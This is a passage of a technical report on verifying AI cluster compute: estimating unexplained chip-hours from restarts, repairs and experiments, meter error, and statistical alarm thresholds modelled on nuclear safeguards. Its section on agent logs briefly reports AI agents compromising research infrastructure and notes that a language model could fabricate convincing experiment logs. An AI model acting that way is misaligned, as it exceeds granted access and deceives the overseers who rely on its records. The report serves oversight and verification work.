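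The mix of research can also change quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to higher-security environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, in a group of reinforcement-learning workloads, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work went from about a quarter of the total for these workloads to a tenth, while the total fell by only 2 percent. A meter on the whole cluster would barely have registered the change. OpenAI could report it because it tracks chip allocation by type of model, so at least one developer records more than users, chips and times.

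### Tests before a large run

Some research compute goes to checking that a large run will work. When engineers at Reflection change a low-level software routine or move to another cluster, they test the change as they would any other change to the training method. They first train a series of models of increasing size, called a scaling ladder, to check that the change does not materially affect how well the models learn. When they move between clusters, they also compare the results of individual training steps and test whether the differences average out to zero.

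The compute a ladder uses depends mostly on its largest model. Training operations are proportional to parameters times tokens, so if both shrink by the same factor, a model one eighth the size needs 1/64 of the operations. A ladder of models at 1/32, 1/16 and 1/8 of full size would then need about 2 percent of the final run's operations, and adding one at 1/4 would bring the total to 8 percent. For a run like Beam's pretraining, which had 3.2 million available chip-hours, the smaller ladder would use roughly 66,000 chip-hours and the larger one 270,000, at the same efficiency. These sizes are hypothetical, but a developer that tested ten changes this way could easily use a large fraction of the final run's compute.

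Before committing the whole cluster, Reflection also ran the final software and settings at reduced scale and compared the speed, memory use and training results with its estimates. Such tests use little compute but cannot find every problem.

*From Detection to Recovery* describes one that small tests missed. Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, trained on 60 servers of the South Korean cluster described earlier. Tests on two to four servers went well, but on all 60 the program took over eight hours to load its data and start. The program was supposed to read long stretches of data in order, but the storage system received many small, scattered requests and could not keep up. After engineers reorganized the files and adjusted the storage system, startup took less than eight minutes.

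One eight-hour start on 480 chips takes up 3,840 chip-hours, about 1 percent of the cluster's monthly capacity. Like other loading time, it would add very little to the residual.

Tuning a program's speed is different, because the chips must train at full power to give a useful measurement. When the Solar Open team went from 16 servers to 60, speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per chip, and the team had to try several arrangements to recover it. Two other software fixes each raised the speed by about 14 percent. If the team had needed 20 one-hour trials on all 60 servers, they would have used 9,600 chip-hours, or 2.6 percent of a month's capacity. On a power meter, each trial would look like a real training run that was abandoned soon after it started.

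Profiling, which measures how long each part of a program takes, can happen as part of the main run. Reflection left its tracing software on throughout training, with negligible effect on speed. Collecting other measurements slowed training more. On about 6,000 chips, it initially added around 15 seconds to each step where Reflection collected them, until a new system cut this to about 1 second. A job record includes this time, so it matters only if the verifier calculates chip-hours from an assumed MFU.

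Good engineering practice can make much of this activity easier to explain. Reflection prepared one fixed software package for Beam's jobs, relaunches and debugging sessions, so a verifier could at least establish which software a session began with. Its staff wrote down every failure and restart in a shared logbook, and the tracing software recorded what each machine was doing and at which training step.

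But a verifier may need more detailed records than the operator does. The 1.7 days when Reflection used Beam's cluster for other purposes come to about 251,000 chip-hours. Reflection had no reason to give more detail in a technical report, but a verifier would need to know what the cluster was used for.

### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents do a growing share of this research. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although it also had more compute. Agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

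OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Udinmwen (2026) summarizes its results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but at only about 25 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models.

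An agent uses compute both to run the language model that produces its reasoning and code and to run its experiments. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of agent output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If compute accounts for half of that price and an H100-hour costs $2, the median researcher's agents used about six H100s around the clock. A researcher at the 90th percentile, at more than $7,000 a day, would have needed over 70. The serving system should log these model requests like any others.

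The compute used by failed experiments is harder to estimate. OpenAI's September report does not give the chip-hours used by failed attempts, and success rates are not enough to calculate them, because an agent may give up early on some tasks and repeat a failing experiment many times on others. If every attempt at the two-to-four-hour tasks used the same amount of compute, 54 percent of it would have gone to attempts that failed or needed help. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

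Agents should make it easier for an honest operator to explain research compute. A person who debugs a program in a terminal may leave only the scheduler's entry. An agent normally leaves a log of the request it received, the commands it ran and the results. If the log also includes the job's ID, a verifier can trace a burst of activity on eight chips to a specific question a researcher asked.

As agents take over debugging, more of it may also leave such logs. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI has also used software to sort its agents' work by research activity and to judge whether tasks succeeded, although it had to leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A verifier could use similar tools on logs too long for people to read.

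The logs can be trusted only as far as the systems that store them are secure. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An operator should keep the logs where agents cannot change them. A dishonest operator could also have a language model write convincing logs for experiments that never happened, so the verifier would still have to check that the logs fit the metered power, network traffic and timing, and repeat a sample of the work.

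### How much research compute remains unexplained

A rough estimate can start from the job sizes on Meta's cluster, where jobs smaller than one server used at most 10 percent of the GPU time. The next table divides 1,000 active chip-hours of research. It assumes that 1 percent of the activity bypasses the scheduler, and that the operator can no longer produce the code and settings for half of the chip-hours used by small jobs and 2 percent of those used by larger jobs. No published data support these three assumptions, so an operator should replace them with its own measurements.

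| Activity | Active chip-hours | Unexplained if any job record is enough | Unexplained if the verifier also wants code and settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jobs on one server or more | 890 | 0 | 18 |
| Jobs smaller than one server | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Work outside the scheduler | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 | 78 |

If research uses two thirds of a developer's compute, as it seems to have done at OpenAI in 2024, it would leave 0.7 percent of all active chip-hours unexplained under the looser rule and 5.2 percent under the stricter one. Routine repair tests would add only about 0.05 percent, even if the operator recorded none of them. The verifier's choice of rule could therefore affect the unexplained share more than hardware faults do.

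Small jobs contribute most of the average under the stricter rule, but large jobs cause most of the variation. Meta lets a job run for up to seven days. If a 1,024-chip experiment ran that long and the researcher then deleted its code, 172,000 chip-hours would become unexplained, or 1.8 percent of the larger cluster's monthly use. The cluster receives so many small jobs that a few more with missing code would hardly change the total. Jobs on 256 or more chips are few enough to check individually. Together they occupied about 8,800 chips on average, so no more than about 34 could have been running at a typical moment.

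## Add up the estimate for a whole cluster

An operator can combine its estimates for restarts, repairs and experiments with one formula:

Residual share = Σ sᵢ × (1 − cᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of the cluster's capacity that source i uses while the chips are active, and cᵢ is the record coverage of that activity. If experiments used 15 percent of capacity and records explained 90 percent of that, experiments would add 1.5 percent of capacity to the residual.

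The worked example is again a cluster of 16,384 chips in 2,048 servers, with about 11.8 million available chip-hours in 30 days. One long training run uses most of the cluster, and researchers use the rest for experiments.

### How much capacity each source uses

| Source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated steps in the long run | 1.5% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Activity while the long run restarts | 0.15% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
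| Tests of new, suspected and repaired servers | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Experiments, debugging and profiling | 8% | 15% | 30% |

In the central case, training that the operator keeps takes about 80 percent of capacity, including time spent saving checkpoints. About 2 percent of capacity is idle.

The low and central values for repeated steps assume that the operator saves checkpoints at the best interval. The low value uses 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, the rate on Meta's 32,000-chip job, and the central value uses 4.2, the rate for Llama 3. The high value also uses Llama 3's rate but assumes that the operator saves a checkpoint only every half hour.

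Each restart takes five minutes. No source measures how active the chips are during a restart, so the table shows results for assumed activity levels of 10, 25 and 100 percent. The high value also uses a rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, the average on Meta's larger research cluster.

For server tests, the low value is based on testing ten returned servers a day for 2.5 hours each. The central value increases the testing time to a full day per server, and the high value adds a one-day search of the whole cluster for silent data corruption.

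The low value for experiments comes from Beam's pretraining, when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of 21.9 days. The 15 and 30 percent values are assumptions. Research takes a much larger share of a developer's total compute, but developers can do most of it on other clusters.

### How complete the records are

No published study appears to measure record coverage directly. Lei and colleagues came closest, matching every second of each chip's power readings on an academic cluster to the scheduler's records. They attributed 93 percent of the chips' energy to user jobs and the other 7 percent to chips that were unallocated or idle.

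That 7 percent, about 5,200 kWh, may include no unexplained computing. If idle chips drew 35 watts, as the cluster's L40S chips did, they would use that much energy by going without jobs for about a quarter of the month. Between 93 and 100 percent of the recorded energy was therefore accounted for. But users could opt out of the study, and Lei and colleagues discarded readings they could not reliably match to a job, even though those are the ones a verifier would want to count.

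Short jobs are the most likely to have poor records. In the same study, jobs of under two hours, which include most debugging and interactive sessions, used 9 percent of the energy attributed to jobs. That gives a rough idea of their share of compute.

Coverage also depends on which details the verifier needs. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examined about 40 million job execution records released by Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. The field showing whether a job ever became ready to run was empty in only 1 percent of records, but the field identifying the job was empty in 89 percent. The records also had no times, so a verifier could not match them to meter readings hour by hour. Alibaba's internal records may be more complete than the public ones.

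Some companies seem to keep fairly good records of failures. Salpekar and colleagues named a cause for all but 7 of the 678 interruptions on Meta's 32,000-chip job. Reflection recorded 99 failures during Beam's main reinforcement-learning run, and for all but one it recorded whether software or staff had restored service. On Lablup's smaller cluster, 4 of 21 server failures had no known cause. But these figures only count failures, and a single unexplained failure could involve days of unrecorded testing.

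Existing data might support a better estimate. Shin describes a year of power readings from Summit, a US supercomputer with 4,626 servers, alongside records of more than 840,000 jobs. Comparing the two could give a measurement of how much power the servers used outside recorded jobs. Summit mostly ran scientific programs, so the share of power use that its job records account for might differ from the share on an AI cluster.

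### The residual with three sets of records

The operator could offer the verifier three increasingly complete sets of records. The smallest covers only experiments that finished normally and the training steps that went into the final model. The next covers every job attempt and checkpoint, including failures. The fullest set adds logs of server repairs and tests.

The set for completed work has to include the log of surviving steps because the scheduler's "completed" label would be almost useless for a long run. At Llama 3's rate, the run would be interrupted about 260 times in the month. If the operator submitted a new job after each interruption, only the last job could end normally.

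This table gives the assumed coverage for each source.

| Source | Completed work only | Every attempt and checkpoint | Attempts, checkpoints and repair logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training that is kept | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated steps | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Activity during restarts | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Server tests | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Experiments, debugging and profiling | 35% | 99% | 99% |

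Only the 35 percent is based on a measurement. It is the middle of the range that *Semantic-Aware Scheduling* gives for the share of resources used by jobs that eventually complete. The zeros follow from what each set of records leaves out, and the other values are guesses. The 99 percent for experiments comes from the earlier assumption that 1 percent of research activity bypasses the scheduler.

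Multiplying each share by its uncovered fraction and adding the results gives the residual for the whole cluster.

| Records the verifier accepts | Low shares | Central shares | High shares | Central case in chip-hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completed work only | 6.9% | 12.8% | 33% | 1,500,000 |
| Every attempt and checkpoint | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 114,000 |
| Attempts, checkpoints and repair logs | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 26,000 |

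In the central case, the unexplained compute equals about 2,100 chips running all month if the verifier accepts only completed work, 160 if it accepts every attempt, and 37 if it also accepts repair logs. The high column shows a month in which every source is at its high value, which would be very unlucky.

The range within each row comes only from the shares. The coverage values could also be wrong, so the 0.2 percent is a target for a careful operator and should not be taken as a typical result.

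### Which inputs matter most

Records of failed and cancelled experiments make the largest difference. In the central case, accepting them lowers the residual by 9.6 percentage points, out of a total fall of 11.8 points when the verifier accepts every attempt. The operator only has to keep these records to get this improvement, and does not need to run fewer experiments or have better hardware.

The next table starts from the central case with every attempt recorded and changes one input at a time.

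| Change | Without repair logs | With repair logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Repeated steps rise from 1.9 to 6.3 percent of capacity | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Experiments rise from 15 to 30 percent | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 percent of the records for kept training are missing | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| The verifier also wants code and settings for experiments | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Activity during restarts rises from 0.6 to 3.2 percent | 2.3% | 0.4% |
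| Server tests rise from 0.5 to 3.8 percent | 4.3% | 0.4% |

Repeated steps add little to the estimate because job records cover nearly all of them. Tripling them adds less than 0.1 percentage points, even though they are a large part of the losses that operators publish.

Tests matter most if the operator has no repair logs, but once it has them, the quality of its ordinary records matters more. The long run uses so much of the cluster that a small gap in its records outweighs everything else. If the scheduler overwrote the record of one three-hour attempt on all the chips, 0.4 percent of the month's capacity would become unexplained, about twice the whole residual in the central case with repair logs.

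Asking for code and settings has a similar effect. Under the earlier assumptions about research compute, it raises the share of unexplained experiments from 1 percent to 7.8 percent. The verifier would need to decide whether the extra evidence is worth that increase, or ask for it only for large experiments.

### Other kinds of cluster

The same coverage values give quite different results for other clusters. All figures in this table are shares of capacity, and the last three columns give the residual.

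| Cluster | Repeated steps | Restart activity | Tests | Experiments | Completed work only | Every attempt | With repair logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Central case | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 15% | 13% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Mature, with one long run | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 2% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| New, in its first month | 1.9% | 0.8% | 9.7% | 20% | 25% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Mixed research | In experiments | In experiments | 0.5% | 83% | 54% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
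| 100,000 chips, ordinary training | 6.5% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 chips, fault-tolerant training | 0% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.3% |

The mature cluster has 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days, short repair tests and very few experiments. Even without repair logs, only 0.3 percent of its capacity is unexplained.

A long reinforcement-learning run might leave even less compute unexplained. About 80 percent of the chips in Beam's main reinforcement-learning run generated the model's attempts at tasks, and software could usually replace a failed server among them without restarting the training. Only about 16 percent of the 99 failures were in the training part, where a failure restarted the whole job. At ten minutes each, those restarts would have taken 0.4 percent of the four-week run. Unfinished attempts on failed servers had to start over, but the job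 record would include them.

The new cluster's tests are an assumed 48-hour burn-in of every server and repeated checks that take about 3 percent of capacity, a figure based on the early disruptions in *SIGMA*. Without test logs, the residual is ten times that of the central case. An operator could avoid most of this residual by running the burn-in through the scheduler, which would create job records for it.

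The mixed research cluster has no long run, and its experiments fill 83 percent of capacity, the average utilization on Meta's larger research cluster. The 83 percent is an upper estimate because some reserved chips would be idle. The residual is 1.3 percent if the verifier accepts any job record, but about 7 percent if it also wants code and settings. Repair logs make little difference under either rule.

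For 100,000 chips, the table uses Meta's estimate that ordinary training would be productive only 44 percent of the time, and its figure of 80 percent for fault-tolerant training. The table again assumes that chips are active for a quarter of the lost time. At that scale, restarts become the main source of unexplained compute if the operator has no repair logs. In ordinary training, the 7 percent would equal about 7,300 chips running all month, nearly half the size of the smaller cluster.

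The fault-tolerant figure is probably too high. The job stays open while one copy of the model restarts, so the job's record should cover more than half of the restart activity. The ordinary figure depends heavily on how active the chips are during a ten-minute restart. If they were active for a tenth of that time instead of a quarter, the residual without repair logs would fall from 7 to about 3 percent.

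### Double counting

Some activity fits more than one row of the estimate. Suppose an experiment on 1,024 chips runs for 48 hours, fails six times and is then cancelled. With hourly checkpoints, it would repeat about three hours of work. Its 49,152 chip-hours already include 3,072 for the repeated steps, so counting those 3,072 again under interruptions would overstate the experiment's compute by 6 percent.

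To prevent this, the operator can assign each active chip-hour to the job that held the chip, and count repeated steps separately only for the long run. The entry for tests should include only hours outside any job. For the same reason, the estimate for the mixed research cluster has no separate entries for repeated steps and restarts.

Work lost in jobs that the scheduler stops to make room for others can also be counted twice. Kokolis and colleagues estimated the work lost in each interrupted job by multiplying its number of chips by half an hour, or by its running time if that was shorter. On Meta's larger research cluster, 16 percent of the work lost to hardware failures was in jobs that were stopped only because a failed job needed their chips to restart. An operator could easily list that work once as a result of the failure and again as an unfinished experiment.

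Counting alerts instead of failures would also inflate the estimate. On the same cluster, 43 percent of PCIe errors came with a second alert for a chip that had dropped off its connection, and 21 percent came with a third alert as well. If each alert added a restart and a test to the estimate, one broken chip could count three times.

A simple check is to add up all the active and idle shares, including training that the operator keeps. They total 100 percent in the central case. A higher total would mean the operator had counted something twice.

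### Meter error

So far the estimate assumes that the verifier measures active chip-hours perfectly. Errors in the meters and changes in the chips' speed need separate terms:

Measured residual share = Σ sᵢ × (1 − cᵢ) + meter error + speed error

Either of the new terms can be negative, in which case it would hide some unexplained activity.

Electricity meters are sold in accuracy classes. Under reference conditions, a class 0.5 meter should be accurate to within about 0.5 percent, and a class 1 meter to within about 1 percent. Laboratory instruments can be more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a calibrated meter on the four power supplies of a server with four H100 chips, with a stated accuracy of 0.07 percent of the reading plus 0.04 percent of the measuring range. If the server drew 3,500 watts in total, and each supply had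 a range of 4,000 watts, the error could be up to about 9 watts, or 0.25 percent. At 1,000 watts, it could be up to about 0.7 percent, because the part that depends on the range stays the same.

Built-in sensors are harder to judge. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) ran small test programs on more than 70 Nvidia chips to see how their sensors behave, checked the sensors' accuracy against an external meter, and proposed a standard procedure for accurate readings. Matching readings are not always good evidence of accuracy. In *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023), two parts of a server reported the same total power, but both readings may have come from the same sensors, so the researchers could not determine how accurate they were. So a verifier would need at least some meters that do not depend on the operator's hardware.

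A meter's position can matter more than its accuracy. On Frontier, a US supercomputer, sensors on the server boards read slightly higher than those inside the chips because the board sensors measure power before the final voltage conversion. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) found the difference consistent across repeated runs, so a verifier could probably measure it once and correct for it.

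The gap is larger for meters outside the servers. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) compared wall meters on Sierra, another US supercomputer, with the servers' own sensors. Each wall meter covered 360 servers. Losses in power supplies and elsewhere came to 15 percent, and network switches used another 15 watts per server. If a verifier converted the example cluster's energy readings into chip-hours without subtracting a 15 percent loss, it could overcount by nearly 1.8 million chip-hours. That is more than the honest residual when the verifier accepts only completed work.

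These errors have much less effect if the verifier uses power only to decide whether each chip is active. On a server drawing 10 kilowatts, a 1 percent meter error is 100 watts, far less than the roughly 865 watts that one B300 adds when it goes from idle to training. With a meter on each server, the error in active chip-hours should therefore be close to zero for chips that are clearly idle or clearly training. Hung jobs and lightly used chips would still cause some mistakes.

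Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server. They say a few standard meters might be enough for a whole data center, while measuring each chip precisely might require changing the server's design. Finer metering generally reduces the error.

More meters also help if their errors are independent. If each of 2,048 server meters had a random error of about 1 percent, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total energy would be off by about 0.02 percent (1 percent divided by the square root of 2,048). A shared calibration error would not cancel. If all the meters read 1 percent too high and the verifier converted energy into chip-hours, it would find about 118,000 extra chip-hours at full load, slightly more than the central residual with every attempt recorded.

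### Daily changes in speed

Chip speed also varies during the day. Baker and colleagues quote Meta's observation that Llama 3's training throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day when they explain that a chip's maximum clock speed depends on its cooling and the temperature around it.

Like other slowdowns, this variation adds nothing to the residual if the verifier counts active chip-hours and accepts job records. It does affect the residual if the verifier instead calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed, although a wrong assumption about MFU could cause a much larger error.

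Suppose throughput varies by 2 percent between the fastest and slowest times of day, and the verifier measures the reference speed at the fastest time. The run would then average about 1 percent slower than the reference. In the central case, that would leave about 94,000 chip-hours of kept training unexplained over the month. Averaging the reference speed over several full days would remove most of this error from a monthly total, but a check lasting a few hours could still be off by 1 percent in either direction. A reference speed measured in a cool month might also be too high for a hot one, so the verifier should measure it again when the seasons change.

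## Set an alarm threshold

Once the verifier knows the average residual, variation around that average limits what it can detect. A cluster that recorded every job attempt might leave 1 percent of its capacity unexplained in an average month, as in the central case above. If it left exactly 1 percent every month, the verifier could subtract that amount and question any excess, however small. The same would be true of a constant 7 percent. A cluster that averages 1 percent but sometimes reaches 4 is much harder to check, because 3 percent of undeclared work in a quiet month produces the same residual as a bad month with no undeclared work.

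### The smallest diversion a verifier can reliably detect

The standard deviation, s, measures this variation. If honest residuals follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two thirds of months fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The verifier chooses how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it will accept missing a violation. Two formulas follow:

T = mean + z_a × s

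D = (z_a + z_b) × s

T is the residual that triggers an alarm, and D is the smallest amount of undeclared work that the verifier can reliably detect. z_a and z_b are the accepted rates of false alarms and misses, converted into standard deviations (2.33 for a rate of 1 percent and 1.64 for 5 percent).

Undeclared work shifts the whole bell curve upward. When the shift equals D, the average residual is z_b standard deviations above the threshold, so the residual falls below the threshold in only the accepted share of months.

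Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 1 percent of capacity, and the verifier accepts a 1 percent false-alarm rate and a 5 percent miss rate. The threshold is then 3.3 percent, and D is about 4 percent. On the 16,384-chip cluster, D equals about 650 chips running all month. An operator that used 2.3 percent of capacity for undeclared work would avoid an alarm about half the time.

The mean affects T but not D. Better records still help, mainly because they reduce the variation. The 1 percent standard deviation is an assumption.

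### False alarms across many sites

An agreement that required monthly tests at 50 sites would involve 600 tests a year. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, those tests would produce an average of six false alarms a year, even if every operator were honest. Weekly tests would produce an average of 26.

| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms a year, 50 sites tested monthly | D, with 5 percent misses |
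|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 30 | 3.3 × s |
| 1% | 6 | 4.0 × s |
| 0.17% | 1 | 4.6 × s |
| 0.017% | 0.1 | 5.2 × s |

Under the normal model, a verifier could cut false alarms from six a year to one a decade by accepting a D about a third larger. The larger D is worth accepting if false accusations could end the agreement. But this estimate relies on the extreme end of the bell curve, where real data are least likely to follow the model.

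The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has faced the same choice. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues use a 5 percent probability for both false alarms and misses, which gives the factor of 3.3 in the first row. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that an advisory group proposed the IAEA's numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

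Lyman (2005) argues in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that inspectors should accept more false alarms in exchange for better detection, as people do at airport security. This tradeoff would be harder to justify for compute, at least at first. Airport staff can resolve a false alarm in minutes by searching a bag, but nobody has yet shown how quickly a verifier could resolve one at a data center.

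### Random and systematic errors

A verifier can also look at several months together, which reduces random errors because they differ from month to month and partly cancel. For example, one month may have unusually many restarts. Systematic errors, however, persist, such as those from a calibration fault shared by all the meters or a power cutoff that always counts some idle chips as active.

Burr and colleagues treat each nuclear measurement as the true value plus one error of each kind. The systematic error stays the same throughout an inspection period and may change when somebody recalibrates the instrument. For a residual averaged over n months, if the systematic error never changes:

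s of the average = √(random² ÷ n + systematic²)

The next table compares two clusters that both have a monthly standard deviation of 1 percent. In the first, all the error is random. In the second, the random part is 0.8 percent and the systematic part is 0.6 percent, which combine to 1 percent.

| Period | D, all random | D, partly systematic | Total compute at D, all random | Total compute at D, partly systematic |
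|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4% of a month's capacity | 4% of a month's capacity |
| 3 months | 2.3% | 3.0% | 7% | 9% |
| 12 months | 1.1% | 2.6% | 14% | 31% |

Averaging lets the verifier detect undeclared use of a smaller share of capacity, but the total an operator could conceal still grows with time. An operator that spreads the work over a longer period can therefore accumulate more undeclared compute than one that does it all in a month. Even a modest systematic error more than doubles the total an operator could conceal in a year.

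An error in the mean is systematic too. If an operator's records have improved since the verifier set the baseline, and the verifier doesn't know, the operator gains the same allowance for undeclared work every month. If the operator was already doing undeclared work when the verifier measured the baseline, the allowance will include that work. The verifier should therefore measure the baseline while it has unusually good access to the site, and compare it with similar clusters elsewhere.

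### Why failures break the normal model

The normal model suits nuclear accounting fairly well because each balance combines many separate measurements, and their total error tends to follow a bell curve. It may suit a cluster less well because the residual can depend on a few large events, and failures often share a cause.

Because many failures on Meta's larger research cluster shared a cause, its failure rate varied much more than it would have if they were independent. At the cluster's average of 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, 2,000 servers would have about 390 failures in 30 days. If the failures were independent, the standard deviation would be about 20, the square root of 390, and the rate should nearly always stay between 5.8 and 7.2. The actual rate, as noted earlier, ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5.

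Rare searches for faulty chips have a similar effect on the residual. Suppose the central-case cluster has no repair logs and leaves 1.0 percent unexplained in eleven months of the year. In the twelfth, staff spend a day testing every server for silent data corruption, and the residual rises to 4.3 percent. The yearly mean is about 1.3 percent and the standard deviation 0.9 percent, so the formula for a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives a threshold of 3.4 percent.

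With that threshold, the search always triggers an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 8 percent instead of 1 percent. Across 50 such sites, the verifier would get 50 false alarms a year. In each of the other eleven months, the operator could use 2.4 percent of capacity for undeclared work without any risk of an alarm.

An empirical baseline sets the threshold from past residuals, for example at the highest value seen in honest operation, so it doesn't assume a bell curve. But it needs many observations. Burr and colleagues calculate that it takes 93 to be 95 percent confident that the range from lowest to highest covers at least 95 percent of future values. One site tested monthly would need almost eight years to collect them. Fifty sites would need only two months, but their residuals might not be comparable, and one software bug could affect many sites at once.

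Assuming a normal distribution reduces the amount of data needed, but a short history still requires a higher threshold. With a known standard deviation, a 5 percent false-alarm rate requires a threshold 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. If the verifier has to estimate the mean and standard deviation and wants to be 99 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, Burr and colleagues give a multiplier of 3.74 instead of 1.65 for ten observations, and 2.52 for thirty. These figures assume independent observations. Systematic errors that differ between inspection periods make false alarms harder to limit. In an example with ten measurements in each of three periods, and random and systematic errors of equal size, a multiplier of 1.65 had only a 38 percent chance of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent.

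For a cluster, the verifier would probably do better to predict each month's residual from that month's events. It could predict more unexplained compute after a delivery of new servers or a declared search for faulty chips, then compare the actual residual with that prediction. It would need evidence that these events took place, because an operator could otherwise announce a search whenever it wanted a larger allowance.

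Repair logs would reduce the variation more directly. If they explained 95 percent of testing, as assumed earlier, the search would raise the residual by less than 0.2 percentage points. The yearly standard deviation from searches would fall from 0.9 to about 0.05 percent, and D from 3.6 to 0.2 percent. Other errors, such as meter errors, would then set the limit.

### Tests that accumulate evidence

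An operator that expects a monthly threshold could stay below it and continue for a long time. Cumulative tests look for small excesses that persist. Burr and colleagues describe one called Page's test, which keeps a running score:

New score = max(0, old score + x − k)

Here x is the month's residual minus the expected residual, divided by the standard deviation. The verifier subtracts a fixed amount, k, each month, so ordinary variation in an honest cluster usually leaves the score near zero. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a limit, h. The best k is half the excess that the verifier most wants to detect.

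Suppose an operator runs undeclared work equal to one standard deviation every month, or 1 percent of capacity in the running example. A monthly threshold with a 1 percent false-alarm rate has a 9 percent chance of detecting this each month, so detection takes 11 months on average. With k at 0.5, the score rises by an average of half a point a month. A limit of about 2.8 also gives one false alarm per 100 months, but detection takes about six months.

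Page's test is worse than the monthly threshold at detecting sudden diversions. If the score starts at zero and the operator adds four standard deviations of undeclared work in a single month, Page's test has about a 75 percent chance of raising an alarm that month, compared with 95 percent for the monthly threshold. Burr and colleagues suggest running two versions of the test together, one tuned for abrupt losses and the other for slow ones. The verifier would have to raise both limits somewhat to keep the total number of false alarms from rising.

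Burr and colleagues point out that if inspectors judge each year separately, a plant could make detection less likely by diverting half of a given amount late in one year and half early in the next. A running score that carries over from December to January would reduce this problem.

Slow losses can go unnoticed for months even when no one is trying to hide them. Lyman describes a leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, where solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium escaped from a pipe. The loss grew steadily for eight months before the plant's accounting staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005.

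Clustered failures can also cause false alarms in cumulative tests. A bad batch of network cards could raise the residual for three months in a row, just as a small secret project would. In nuclear accounting, successive balances are related because the closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next. Inspectors can correct for this by subtracting the value predicted from earlier balances, then testing what remains. A verifier could do the same for a cluster if it had enough data to learn how one month's residual relates to the next. The correction might also remove part of a real, steady diversion, so the verifier should keep the uncorrected series too.

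Combining different measurements may help more than refining a test that uses only one. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) simulated an enrichment plant that diverted material during some shipments and raised its power use by an average of one standard deviation to keep those shipments on schedule. A cumulative test that analyzed two kinds of data jointly did significantly better than methods that analyzed them separately. The data came from a simulation, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to AI clusters. Joint analysis will probably still help, because undeclared training should affect a cluster's network traffic as well as its active chip-hours.

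### What an undetected excess could train

The seriousness of an undetected excess depends on the size of the cluster. Five percent of a 100,000-chip cluster is 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so 5,000 chips for 90 days would qualify. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the total would be:

5,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

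An H100 reaches that speed at about 40 percent MFU. The newer chips that trained Beam reached it at their average MFU of 18 percent. At 40 percent, they would have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the same 90 days.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither law bans training above its threshold, but both indicate what legislators have considered large. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

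| Training run or legal threshold | Operations | Concealed run as a share of it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beam's pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 470% |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 160% |
| Llama 3, largest model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 41% |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 16% |
| Grok 4, estimated | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3% |

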